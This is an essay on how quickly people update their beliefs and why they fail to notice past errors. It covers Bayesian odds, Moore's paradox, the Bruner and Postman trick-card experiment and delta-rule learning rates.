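# How Quickly People Absorb New Evidence, and Why It Is Hard to Notice That Reality Differs from What One Believed

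## What is hard about seeing that a belief is wrong?

Updating is changing a belief in response to new evidence. Psychologists measure how quickly and how far people update. Philosophers ask what a belief is and when someone ought to give one up. A looser group of writers on rationality, much of whose work appears on the web forum LessWrong, gives advice on how to update well. All three groups encounter the odd fact that someone can adjust to evidence that contradicts what they expected without ever noticing that they had expected something else.

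Human weaknesses explain part of the difficulty, since memory is unreliable and people like to have been right. But some of it follows from what it is to believe something, and applies just as much to an honest and careful reasoner.

### The map and the territory

The standard comparison for this subject is between a map and its territory, where the map is a person's beliefs about the world and the territory is the world itself. *The Map Is Not the Territory* (Batista, 2016) quotes the best-known line of Alfred Korzybski, an early-twentieth-century Polish philosopher: "A map is not the territory it represents." The paper illustrates this with a picture of a map of the United States. People asked what it is will probably first answer "the United States", although it is a reproduction of a digital file of a photograph of a paper map.

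People cannot look up from their beliefs at the world as a hiker looks up from a map at a hill, because looking at the world is how they form their beliefs, and those beliefs already shape what they see. "What we really believe feels like the way the world is," LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), wrote in *Skill*. On this account, a person who disagrees looks obstinate when in fact the world feels different to them, and being wrong feels just like being right unless one can run some check. One reader commented under the post that the stock examples of certain truth, green grass and blue sky, usually turn out false on inspection. The grass the reader could see from their window that day was brown, and the sky was a whitish grey.

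Suppose a woman is walking to a bakery. Her belief, meaning what she takes to be true, is that the bakery is open. Her credence is how strongly she believes this, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, say 0.90. If she turns into the street and the shop window is dark, that is an anomaly, an observation that her beliefs led her not to expect. Her decision procedure is whatever process in her turns her beliefs into a choice, such as walking on or turning back, even if she couldn't describe it.

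### How far one clue should move her

Bayes' rule gives the credence she should hold after seeing the window. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.90 means odds of 9:1.

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the belief is false)

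Suppose the window is dark on 20 percent of the mornings when the bakery is open, because the baker is working at the back, and on 80 percent of the mornings when it is closed. A dark window is then four times as likely if her belief is false. Her odds of being right fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69. Her credence before the evidence, 0.90, is called her prior, and the credence she should hold after it, 0.69, is called her posterior.

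So she should probably keep walking. A contrary observation should weaken a belief, but often not enough to overturn it, so someone who still holds the belief afterward may be responding correctly to the evidence. She would think the bakery more likely closed than open only after a second, independent clue as strong as the one from the window, which would bring the odds that it is open to 9:16 and her credence to 0.36.

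The philosopher Saul Kripke built a puzzle, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, from the idea that she could skip the arithmetic and ignore the dark window. If she knows that the bakery is open, then she knows that any sign to the contrary is misleading, and one should disregard evidence that one knows to be misleading. So once she knows something, she may disregard all evidence against it. Gilbert Harman answered that acquiring the evidence can itself destroy the knowledge. She may have known when she set out that any dark window would mislead her, but after seeing one she no longer knows it. That seems right, and Bayes' rule gives the same result without using the concept of knowledge, because the window changes her odds whether or not she had already made up her mind.

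### Why nobody catches a present belief being false

None of this explains why she might fail to notice that she had been wrong. The journalist Kathryn Schulz writes in *Being Wrong* (2010) that "to recognize a belief as false is to stop believing it." People can feel many things when they realise they were wrong, but being wrong has no feeling of its own. Schulz compares being wrong to the situation of the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and has not yet looked down.

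Spelled out for any claim p, the argument runs like this.

1. To believe p is to take p to be so.
2. To see that p is false is to take p not to be so.
3. Nobody takes p to be so and not to be so at the same moment.
4. Whoever sees that p is false has therefore already stopped believing p. Nobody sees, of a belief they now hold, that it is false.
5. What a person can see is that a belief they used to hold is false. That takes a comparison between what they believe now and what they remember believing.
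6. The comparison is possible only if the earlier belief has survived in memory.

The woman walks to the bakery thinking it is open, and finds the door locked and a notice on it. She now thinks it is closed, so her belief is correct again. She was mistaken for the whole walk, but she never noticed the mismatch while it lasted. If she remembers what she thought on the way, she can say "I thought it was open." If she doesn't, she knows that the bakery is closed but not that she was wrong about it.

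The logic behind this comes from a puzzle that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raised. McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox* describes how Moore presented it to the university's Moral Sciences Club in 1944, and how Ludwig Wittgenstein, who heard the paper, wrote to him afterwards in great excitement. It may be true that it is raining and that Moore does not believe it is raining. The puzzle is why it is absurd for Moore to say "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is," even though the sentence contains no contradiction.

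The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two readings of the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." On the first, the speaker merely lacks the belief that it is raining. The sentence can then be true, but never while the speaker believes it, because believing the whole sentence involves believing that it is raining, which makes the second half false. On the second, the speaker believes that it is not raining. Anyone who believed the sentence in this sense would also believe that it is raining, so it could be true of them only if they had contradictory beliefs. A person would have to think exactly this second version to catch themselves making a mistake about the weather.

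It is absurd for Moore to say, "It is raining and I do not believe it." Someone else can say this of Moore, and he can say the next day that it was raining and he did not believe it. The absurdity arises only in the first person present, which is the form a person would have to use to report a current error. Wittgenstein made the same observation about grammar when he remarked that if there were a verb meaning "to believe falsely", it would have no significant first person in the present tense. A LessWrong post, *Wittgenstein was wrong*, argues against this remark.

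Philosophers call such claims blindspots, meaning consistent propositions that a particular person cannot rationally believe at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Polar bears have black skin but I believe they do not." A friend can believe this about the speaker on good evidence, but the same evidence cannot persuade the speaker of it. It can only change the speaker's mind about polar bears, which makes the sentence false. The entry calls this "an asymmetry imposed by rationality rather than irrationality". A muddled thinker might believe both halves at once, so consistency is a disadvantage on this one point.

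Future errors are hidden in much the same way. Before the woman turns the corner, she can work out that the window will be dark with probability 0.26 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). A dark window would lower her credence to 0.69, and a lit one would raise it to 0.97 (0.72 ÷ 0.74). Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.90, which is her current credence. She can expect to change her mind, but she cannot expect to lower her credence on average, because then she would have lowered it already. Bas van Fraassen's "principle of reflection" is a related idea. It holds that foreseeing that one will believe something is a reason to believe it now. The principle has exceptions when people expect their judgement to be worse later than it is today. For example, some people limit the money they take to a bar because they expect to make worse decisions after drinking.

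That leaves memory as the only evidence of a past belief, and a thought experiment in the same encyclopedia entry shows why relying on it is difficult. A professor announces a surprise test for either Wednesday or Friday. If it falls on Wednesday, a drug will erase the students' memory of it five minutes after class, and they will fill the gap with a false memory. There is no test on Wednesday. Ten minutes after class, a student correctly remembers this but still does not know it, because a false memory would seem just the same. Anyone aware that memory tends to fill gaps in favour of the present view has a milder version of this problem when asked what they used to think.

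### Exceptions

The argument applies to a wholehearted belief held by someone whose beliefs do not contradict one another, but many real states of mind are neither wholehearted nor consistent.

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, mentions an earlier puzzle about people who say they believe a train leaves at a quarter past ten and then add that they may be mistaken, which seems to express an impossible state of mind. The puzzle disappears if beliefs are treated as degrees of confidence, or credences, because a credence of 0.90 that the train leaves then includes a credence of 0.10 that it does not. Yudkowsky recommends probabilities because the world is one way or the other, so a number like 75 percent reminds people that it describes their beliefs rather than the world.

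Putting a number on a belief helps less than one would hope. A reader with experience of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, objected that forecasters there gave a 75 percent chance that the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The count already stood at 242,000 and was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, so at that rate it would reach 250,000 in four to eight days. The reader suspected that these forecasters had turned "sure, it's going to happen" into a biggish number without picturing the world in which it did not happen. Even people who mean their numbers have trouble catching themselves with a wrong one, because someone who is thinking straight and judges that the evidence supports 0.69 no longer has a credence of 0.90. A credence that slides from 0.90 to 0.69 to 0.36 also involves no moment of discovery, so the change may be even easier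 to miss than an outright reversal.

Makinson's own puzzle is about an author who apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain in the book. His example was Raymond Wilder's 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, whose 1982 reprint included three pages of errata. Wilder believed each statement in his book, but because authors make mistakes, he also believed that at least one of them was false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson tentatively suggested that each belief is rational but the whole collection is not, an implication he admitted was perhaps unwelcome. Others, following Henry Kyburg, deny that rationally believing each of many things commits a person to believing them all together.

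Credences remove most of the apparent conflict between believing each of one's claims and believing that some of them are wrong. If an author makes 100 independent claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the author can consistently think that at least one is probably false.

So people can believe that they are currently wrong about something, but they cannot say what. The preface amounts to a claim that either the first statement in the book is false and the author believes it, or the second is, and so on to the end. The author can believe this whole claim, even though each of its parts is a blindspot for them. Similarly, people often grant that everyone makes mistakes but are astonished by each of their own. Schulz quotes the psychologist Marc Green, who calls an error "a Mental Act of God" from the point of view of the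 person making it.

Conflicting beliefs are a stronger objection, because they challenge the claim that nobody believes something to be both true and false at once. *Wittgenstein was wrong* argues that people do hold such beliefs, and that they do not fully disavow a belief when they first recognise it as false. The philosopher Grace Helton (2020) gives some good examples in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*. A person waiting for a partner's biopsy result may avoid saying "cancer" aloud, as if saying it could affect the result, while believing that it can't. A man may insist to himself and everyone else that his husband is faithful, yet feel sad each time his husband rings to say he will be working late.

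The first of these people could notice the conflict. So could the woman with the bakery, if it closed for good and a month later she caught herself taking the old turning. She would still be choosing her route based on a belief she had given up. Similarly, someone who has measured two lines in a visual illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer, so they are aware of the error and the correction at the same time. In each case, one part of the person has updated before another, which leaves a conflict they can notice. Quick, thorough updating would remove it. But people can also miss a conflict that is there, as the man with the husband does.

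Surprise seems to be direct awareness of the gap between belief and reality, which the argument implies we cannot see. Donald Davidson held something close to this view in a 1982 essay, where he took surprise to require awareness of the contrast between what one believed and what turned out to be so. In his example, as summarised by the blog Notes from the Wired, a person who believes there is a coin in their pocket and finds none is surprised, while a person with no belief about the coin is not.

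Davidson's account is compatible with the argument, because by the time the hand comes up empty, the person has lost or is losing the belief in the coin, and the contrast is with what they believed a second earlier. The jolt is a very brief memory of an earlier belief. It is also an unreliable sign that a belief was false. Morton (2014) points out in *surprise* that people raise their eyebrows when a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, even if they know that this happens one time in sixteen. Those people had no false belief to correct. Helton's earlier paper, *The Revisability View of Belief*, leaves room for people to revise beliefs without being aware of it, in which case they could lose a false belief without any jolt.

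### Whether a belief that cannot move is a belief

Helton's main question is a different one. Everything above assumes that beliefs respond to evidence. What about a state that cannot?

Helton argues that a mental state is not a belief if the person is unable to revise it in response to evidence. Anyone who believes something is rationally required to revise that belief when they have strong evidence against it that nothing else outweighs. But people can only be rationally required to do what their existing psychological mechanisms and skills allow. Someone who reads no Mandarin, for example, has no duty to change their mind because of a Mandarin text. So anyone who really believes something is able to give it up when the evidence calls for that, and a state they cannot give up is something else, perhaps a supposition or a pretence.

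Helton's test case is Sheryl, who learns on good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion whose only effect is that she cannot revise this view. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends tell her repeatedly, and she even wanders into the Sunday market by accident, but she still goes to the usual spot every Friday. Most people would say she believes the market is on Fridays, since she sincerely asserts it, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton replies that none of these is enough for belief. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student proving that no triangle has four sides reasons from the supposition that one does.

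The hardest premise to defend is that people are obligated to do only what they are able to do. Sharon Ryan objected that a person may love a friend too much to be capable of believing her a thief, and still ought to believe it when the evidence is overwhelming. Helton answers that affection is a mental state, not a mechanism or a skill, so it blocks the person's ability to believe this without removing it. The earlier paper compares this to a fragile glass in thick padding, which will not break when struck but is still fragile. For many human beliefs, strong emotion or inattention blocks the ability in the same way.

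This defence is neat but hard to apply. Lifelong affection and a lesion can look the same to an observer, who can seldom find out whether the belief would go if the affection went. The theory is therefore not much use for sorting actual stubborn people into believers and pretenders. Whichever label is correct, Sheryl's decision procedure still leads her to an empty lot on Friday.

Helton's distinction between being able to revise a belief and being inclined to does carry over. Evidence that people often fail to give up a belief does not show that they were unable to. She cites work by Schwind and colleagues (2012) in which people moderated their views when encouraged to consider opposing evidence.

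### What "fast" can mean

"Quickly" can refer to three different quantities, so the same person on the same morning can absorb new evidence quickly by one measure but not by another.

One delay is recognition time, the time a person needs to see an unexpected thing correctly. Someone expecting a lit window may need a moment longer to see that it is dark. Recognition time is measured in seconds or fractions of a second.

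Speed can also mean the share of the warranted change that a person makes for each piece of evidence, however long that takes. People who call someone "slow to change their mind" usually mean this. The dark window warrants lowering the woman's confidence from 0.90 to 0.69. If she lowers it only to 0.80, she has made a little under half of the warranted change, or nearly 60 percent if it is measured in log odds, the natural unit for Bayes' rule.

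Schulz thinks people can lose the ability to recover an old view almost as soon as they realise it is wrong, because realising this nearly always means acquiring its replacement in the same moment. The discarded belief then seems remote, as if they had never taken it all that seriously. The LessWrong post *Map Errors* describes how people usually react to a path that ends in a cliff. They scratch out that part of the map, redraw it and walk on, without questioning any related belief. A map corrected in this way may show no trace of the correction. Psychologists use the term "belief memory bias" for the tendency to remember an earlier belief as closer to the present one than it was.

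A result about one of these quantities cannot be used to infer the others. An experiment in which people misread an odd object for half a second does not show how much weight they give it once they have seen what it is. A forecaster who moves far too little on each piece of news can still look up every earlier view in a written log. Suppose the woman reads the notice on the door, becomes certain that the bakery is closed, and a minute later cannot remember having thought otherwise. She has learned correctly, but she can no longer notice that she was wrong. Suppose instead that she sees the dark window, lowers her probability that the bakery is open from 0.90 to 0.80, and afterwards remembers having been at 0.80 all along. She has moved about half as far as she should have, and if asked, she will say that the window made no difference.

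## How soon is something unexpected seen for what it is?

Bruner and Postman's *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949) describes the classic experiment on recognition time. Each of 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe saw five playing cards, one after another. Between one and four of the five were the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades.

The students looked into a tachistoscope, a device that shows a picture for a precisely controlled fraction of a second. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on in 17 steps up to a full second. After every exposure the student reported everything they saw or thought they saw. A card counted as recognised once the student had named it correctly twice in a row. If the student had not done this after 51 exposures, the experimenters moved on to the next card.

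On average, students needed to see a normal card for 28 milliseconds to recognise it and a trick card for 114, about four times as long. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7 percent of the trick cards by one second.

These thresholds measure how long a single exposure lasted, not how long the student took to get the card right. Someone who recognised the red six of spades at 100 milliseconds had already looked at it 12 times and reported what they saw each time. Each exposure gave students a chance to correct a wrong first impression or to get more used to it.

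### What the students reported

Nearly everyone began by mistaking the altered cards for ordinary ones. Shown a red six of spades, a student would confidently report the six of spades or the six of hearts, depending on whether they went by the shape or the colour. Bruner and Postman called this dominance, and 27 of the 28 students showed it. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 24 times in a row, and another did so 44 times. On six occasions a student stuck to a wrong report of this kind for more than 50 exposures, from the first look to the last.

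When the trick card was red, half of the students also saw a colour between the one they expected and the one on the card. They described purple, brown, rusty black and "olive drab" spades, and one reported a colour "lighter than black, blacker than red". Bruner and Postman called these reports compromises. They had used poster paint on the cards, and the red came out a little muddy, which could have produced some odd colours by itself. But the normal hearts and diamonds had the same paint, and only 15 percent of students saw compromise colours in those.

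Sixteen students did reasonably well at shorter exposures but then could no longer make sense of the card at all, which the experimenters called disruption. The worst affected student, looking at a red spade for 300 milliseconds, could no longer make out the suit or the colour and added, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!" Disruption never happened with normal cards and was rare even with trick cards, making up about 4 percent of the reports that those 16 students gave before recognising the cards concerned.

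Students were sometimes shocked when they recognized the card. "Good Lord, what have I been saying? That's a red six of spades," one exclaimed. Catching your own error requires comparing a present belief with a remembered one, which was easy here because the student had just been saying the wrong answer aloud, over and over. Other students recognized the card gradually. They reported a reddish tint that grew redder from one exposure to the next until they were calling the card a red spade, so there was no particular moment at which they could have been surprised.

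Some students felt that something was wrong before they could say what. Six of them complained about the direction of the pips, the small suit symbols printed on a card. "The spades are turned the wrong way, I think," said one who was looking at the black four of hearts. This was correct and nearly decisive evidence, since the upper pips point down on a heart and up on a spade. The students who noticed it went on calling the hearts spades, at least for a while. Four of the six eventually recognised their cards and two never did. (Whether people more often miss a mismatch or notice it and let it pass has its own experiments, which come later.)

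### Learning that trick cards exist

The delay shrank quickly with experience. When a trick card was the first card a student saw, the threshold was 360 milliseconds. It fell to 230 for the second trick card and 84 for the third or fourth.

Bruner and Postman attributed the improvement to students coming to expect trick cards. They admitted that their design mixed this up with practice at reading cards in a tachistoscope, since anyone looking at a third trick card had already seen at least two other cards. They could not separate a card's position in the series from the kinds of card before it, because that would have meant comparing groups that differed in size and in the difficulty of their cards. Their best evidence against mere practice came from students who had seen one or more normal cards before their first trick card. These students had a threshold of 420 milliseconds, slightly worse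 than 360, though the difference was not statistically significant. If practice explained most of the improvement, they should have done better. The argument is good, but it rests on a comparison between small groups.

The figures also do not quite fit together. The threshold for the first trick card averaged at least 360 milliseconds across all 28 students, and nobody saw more than four trick cards. If every student had seen four, the overall average would be (360 + 230 + 84 + 84) ÷ 4, or about 190 milliseconds, and it would be higher if some had seen fewer. So the headline figure of 114 milliseconds cannot be a plain average over the same cards. It may leave out the cards that students never recognised, in which case it understates the delay.

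### What Kuhn made of it

The experiment owes much of its fame to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. In the chapter "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries" of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used it as a model of how scientists come to see something new. At first they see only what their training has led them to expect. Then they notice that something is wrong and adjust their categories until they expect the anomaly. Kuhn thought the parallel held "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind", which leaves open whether scientists and the experiment's subjects go through the same mental process.

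Kuhn's retelling is more dramatic than the original. He writes that students who still failed at the longest exposures often suffered acute distress, and gives the "My God!" outburst as an example. But that student was looking at a card for 300 milliseconds, well short of the longest exposure. The students whose failures Bruner and Postman describe in most detail had settled on a wrong answer and kept repeating it, apparently without much distress.

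In a later chapter, *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn wrote that once students had the extra categories they needed, they saw every trick card correctly as soon as they could identify any card at all. The data do not fully support this. After two or three trick cards, the threshold was still 84 milliseconds, three times the average for a normal card.

Philosophers of the time paid little attention to this. Bird (2012) explains in *What Can Cognitive Science Tell Us About Scientific Revolutions?* that they were not used to seeing philosophical conclusions supported by laboratory results.

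### Does a delay mean resistance?

Bruner and Postman interpreted the delay as resistance. They did not think perception was always wishful, but they did think that people ward off the unexpected "for as long as possible and by whatever means available". John Horner and San Tung re-examined the experiment in the *Review of General Psychology* in 2011 and concluded that their findings "are inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Textbooks and philosophers have relied on Bruner and Postman's result for decades, but the replication atlas of FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists only one replication of *On the Perception of Incongruity*. That replication is Horner and Tung's study, *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*, and its outcome is recorded as "mixed". The atlas lists no replication of Horner and Tung's own work.

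The word "resistance" is open to doubt, because a perfectly fair-minded observer would also be slower to recognise a trick card than an ordinary one. Suppose a student thinks that one card in 10,000 has the wrong colour. Suppose also that a brief glimpse of something reddish and spade-shaped is 20 times as likely if the card is a red spade as if it is an ordinary black one. By Bayes' rule, one such glimpse raises the odds of a trick card from about 1:10,000 to 1:500, so "black spade" is still by far the best answer. If the glimpses were independent, it would take four to make a trick card more likely than not, at odds of 16:1.

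Suppose the student has just met a trick card and now expects one card in ten to be another. The odds start at 1:9, and a single glimpse takes them to 20:9. The change in expectation is enough to lower the threshold, without the student having to overcome any reluctance to see trick cards. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the data, where the delay is long at first and much shorter after a few examples.

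This reasoning does not explain why a student can look at a black three of hearts for a full second, three times, and still say "three of spades", even though the evidence is overwhelming by then. Bruner and Postman's explanation is that a first guess tends to stick once it has had a little confirmation, and a heart and a spade do look rather alike. Their procedure encouraged this, because every card was first shown too briefly to see properly and students had to give an answer aloud each time. A fairer test of how long people need would show a trick card once, at one duration, to someone who had not yet guessed. On the evidence available, ordinary inference probably accounts for much of the delay, and early commitment for the cards that students never got right. Neither explanation requires people to have a motive for not seeing the unexpected.

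### Seeing and saying

Bruner and Postman had only the students' reports to go on, so it is hard to tell whether a student who called a red spade black saw black or saw something unclear and gave the most likely answer. Some students reported purple or brown cards, which suggests that expectation changed what they saw, since someone merely guessing at a normal card would have no reason to say "purple". But a student torn between red and black might also say "purple" as a compromise.

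Later experimenters have tried to separate the two. In the usual analysis, sensitivity is how well a person can tell two things apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before giving one answer rather than the other. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, asked 30 people whether a rapid series of 30 striped patches tilted left or right on average. A cue that was right two times in three suggested the answer. It came either before the patches, when it could influence both seeing and deciding, or half a second after the last patch, when it could influence only the decision.

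The late cues biased people's answers more than the early cues did, shifting the criterion by 0.82 on the model's scale, against 0.46. They had the larger effect on 25 of the 30 participants. Early and late cues did not differ in their effect on sensitivity, and people who relied heavily on one kind of cue tended to rely heavily on the other. Bang and Rahnev concluded that expectation changes the decision but not the sensory signal. They also calculated that someone making the best possible use of the cues would have shifted the criterion by 1.13. Their participants therefore gave the expectation too little weight, whereas a general resistance to the unexpected would predict too much.

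Other results suggest that expectations affect the senses. In *Prior Expectations of Motion Direction Modulate Early Sensory Processing* (2020), sounds predicted which way a set of dots would move. People's reports leaned towards the predicted direction even though they were not aware of having any expectation, and the prediction altered sensory processing after about 150 milliseconds. That is probably too late to affect the first wave of signals through the visual system, but it is still a sensory effect. *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* (2024) offers a possible way to reconcile the findings. Expectations may come to affect the senses as people get more practice with a task. A cue learned in a laboratory session might then affect only the answer people give, while years of handling ordinary playing cards might affect how a card looks. Nobody has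 tested this with playing cards.

Knowing an object's typical colour seems to affect how the object looks, so that a grey banana appears slightly yellow. When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they overshoot towards blue. *A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect* (2018) reports that they also tend to pick a bluish banana over a truly grey one as the greyest. Sceptics reply that this is a bias in judgement rather than perception, since the same people can tell that a grey banana matches a grey patch and not a yellow one.

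Plikat, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Memory color influences conscious object perception*, avoided adjustment tasks by showing a different image to each eye. In this situation, called binocular rivalry, people usually see one image for a while and then the other, rather than a blend. When one eye got a yellow banana and the other a blue one, the 24 participants were more likely to see the yellow one first. Across the whole set of objects, the typical colour also stayed in view longer. Plain coloured gratings produced no preference for yellow over blue, so the shape of the object mattered. For red and green objects, the typical colour had no clear advantage at first sight, but it did over longer viewing.

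This is decent evidence that expectation can influence what a person sees when the image is ambiguous. However, ten of the 24 participants knew what the experiment was about, one of them an author, and everyone reported what they saw by pressing one key for the typical colour and another for the odd one. Plikat and colleagues think response bias is an unlikely explanation but recommend methods that don't require participants to report what they see. They also note that in some rivalry experiments the unexpected image dominated instead, perhaps because oddities attract attention. A blue banana in plain view is easy to spot, and expectation seems to have the most effect when the view is poor, as it was for Bruner and Postman's students at 30 milliseconds.

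### From glimpses to beliefs

Each student had two beliefs to revise. One was about the card in front of them, and it lasted from a few exposures to 51. The other was that spades are black and hearts are red in any pack they were likely to meet. This general belief gave way quickly. Seeing one trick card cut the recognition threshold for the next by about a third, and seeing two or three cut it by more than three-quarters, so the students were hardly closed to evidence.

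But these students had no reason to care what colour the cards were. Once a student had seen a red six of spades clearly, there was nothing to argue about, whereas evidence against a political opinion or a medical theory usually leaves room for argument. Bruner and Postman also declined to say whether the students who were most easily disrupted were less tolerant of ambiguity in general, because they had no data on it. So the experiment gives no grounds for thinking that people who get stuck on a card are stubborn about anything else.

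Knowing about the trick cards did not always make them easier to look at. Postman told Kuhn that he found them acutely uncomfortable, even though he knew all about the apparatus and the display.

Kuhn warned that such experiments can only be suggestive about science, because an experimenter knows what the card is and can correct the student, while scientists have nobody to ask. His closest historical parallel is the planet Uranus, which astronomers recorded as a star on at least 17 occasions between 1690 and 1781. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noting that it had moved. In 1781 William Herschel, who had a much better telescope, noticed that it had a visible disk, which is unusual for a star, and announced a comet. Several months later, another astronomer, Lexell, suggested that it was a planet. Like the students' "three of spades", "star" and "comet"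 were normal categories that nearly fit. But the earlier astronomers also had worse telescopes, so some of their delay was more like seeing a card too briefly than like being misled by a fixed idea.

Many scientific anomalies differ from the cards in that people see the discrepancy clearly but do not know which belief to give up. Bird gives the example of the Moon, whose observed motion in the 1740s did not match the predictions that astronomers derived from Newton's theory of gravity. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law itself needed changing, and looking at the Moon for longer would not have settled the question. The mathematician Clairaut eventually traced the discrepancy to approximations in the calculations.

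## Do choices change before a person knows why?

Bruner and Postman's students could show what they had recognised only by naming the card, but people also show what they have taken in by what they do. A commuter whose bus has been running late may start leaving home ten minutes earlier without ever having thought that the service had got worse. The commuter has then adjusted to the evidence in how they act, although no stated belief has changed. This change would be very easy to miss, because there is no earlier statement to compare with the new behaviour.

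### A rule that works without words

A choice can follow evidence in this way if something in the person keeps a running expectation and adjusts it after each outcome. The simplest formula for doing so is the delta rule:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the difference between what a person observed and what they expected. The learning rate is the fraction of that error by which their expectation moves. If someone expects 50 and observes 80, the prediction error is 30, so with a learning rate of 0.3 their expectation rises by 9, to 59. If the next outcome is also 80, the error is 21 and the expectation rises to about 65. With a learning rate of 0, the person would ignore every outcome, and with a learning rate of 1, they would always expect the last outcome to repeat.

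Psychologists developed the delta rule to describe how animals learn, and an animal that cannot state anything can still follow it. The rule also needs hardly any memory. Once the expectation has moved to 59, the old expectation of 50 and the outcome of 80 are no longer stored. Someone who learned by the delta rule alone would adapt well to the world but could not report ever having expected anything else.

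### When to learn quickly

The best learning rate depends on why the prediction was wrong. Nassar's *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (2012) gives the example of a monkey that returns to the same spot each day to look for food. If the amount of food varies from day to day but the spot is as good as ever, the monkey's best prediction is the average of everything it has found there. The delta rule produces this average if the learning rate is 1 on the first day, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, reaching 1/100 on the hundredth. A monkey that barely changes its prediction on the hundredth day is therefore right to do so, though it may look stubborn.

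No fixed learning rate works well both when the source of the evidence is stable and just after it changes. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) gives the example of a stock whose price scatters around $10 with a standard deviation of $1, until a court case ends well and the average jumps to $20. A trader with a learning rate of 0.2 predicts well before the jump, but ten days after it the trader's prediction is still about a dollar too low (10 × 0.8^10 ≈ 1.07). With a learning rate of 0.8, the prediction would be only 40 cents too low after two days. But while the average is stable, that trader's predictions would vary around it with a standard deviation of about 82 cents, compared with 33 cents for the slower trader.

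The solution is to change the learning rate from one outcome to the next. The formula in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* is

learning rate = C + (1 − C) × U

where C is the probability that the source has just changed, and U is how uncertain the person still is about the source's average. If the source has certainly changed, the learning rate is 1, because everything from before the change is irrelevant. If it certainly has not, only U matters, and U shrinks as observations pile up.

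Bayes' rule gives C, the probability that the source has changed. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 300, the source changes on one trial in 25, and a person who expects 50 sees 80. If the source has changed, every number is about equally likely, so the chance of an 80 is about 1/300, or 0.0033. If it has not changed and the numbers have a standard deviation of 10, an 80 is three standard deviations out, with a chance of about 0.00044. Weighting these chances by 0.04 and 0.96 makes C 0.24. If U is 0.1, as it would be after nine earlier numbers from the same source, the learning rate is 0.31. The fixed rate of 0.3 in the first example was about right here, but it would be badly wrong if the numbers were noisier or less noisy.

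| Usual scatter (standard deviation) | Probability that the source has changed | Learning rate | New expectation after seeing 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 59 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 1.00 | 80 |

The same 30-point surprise should therefore move a person by 3 points or by 30, depending on how noisy they think the source is. The size of the move alone doesn't show whether they have reacted too much or too little.

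### How closely people follow the ideal

Nassar and three colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2010. On each trial, people predicted the next number in a series, saw it, and then moved their prediction part of the way towards it. The experimenters could therefore measure the learning rate directly, as the fraction of the distance that people moved. The numbers ran from 0 to 300 and scattered around an average that jumped without warning, about once in 25 trials. People completed four blocks of 200 trials, with standard deviations of 5, 15, 25 and 35, and earned between $8 and $15 depending on their accuracy.

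People raised their learning rates when the average jumped. They also moved further after an error of a given size when the numbers were less noisy, as they should. When the experimenters shuffled each person's learning rates into a random order, the predictions became worse, typically by 2.6 points, so people were giving the extra weight to the right outcomes. But individuals differed widely. One person's average learning rate was 0.07 and another's was 0.71. After expecting 50 and seeing 80, the first would typically move to 52 and the second to 71. Nassar attributes the differences to people's assumptions about how often the source changes. The model also fitted people's behavior better when it gave evidence of a change less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

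Later work suggests that people adapt even better than earlier studies indicated. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, had 96 people move a slider to track a hidden person throwing snowballs, with a new snowball landing every 1.5 seconds. When the thrower moved, people's learning rate rose almost to 1 on the next snowball and then fell back. In a second task, the same people estimated the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from a series of blue and yellow spins. One spin gives much less information than one snowball, so an ideal learner cannot tell at once that the wheel has changed. After a change, people's learning rates rose more gently and were still higher than normal eight spins later. Their estimates correlated with the ideal learner's at 0.96 for the snowballs and 0.80 for the wheel.

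The average learning-rate curves correlated with the ideal at 0.99 in both tasks, but an average over 96 people can hide a lot of individual error. The pattern is reliable, though. *Consistency within change* tested 219 people twice on a similar task and both times found that the learning rate jumped after a change and fell back within a few trials.

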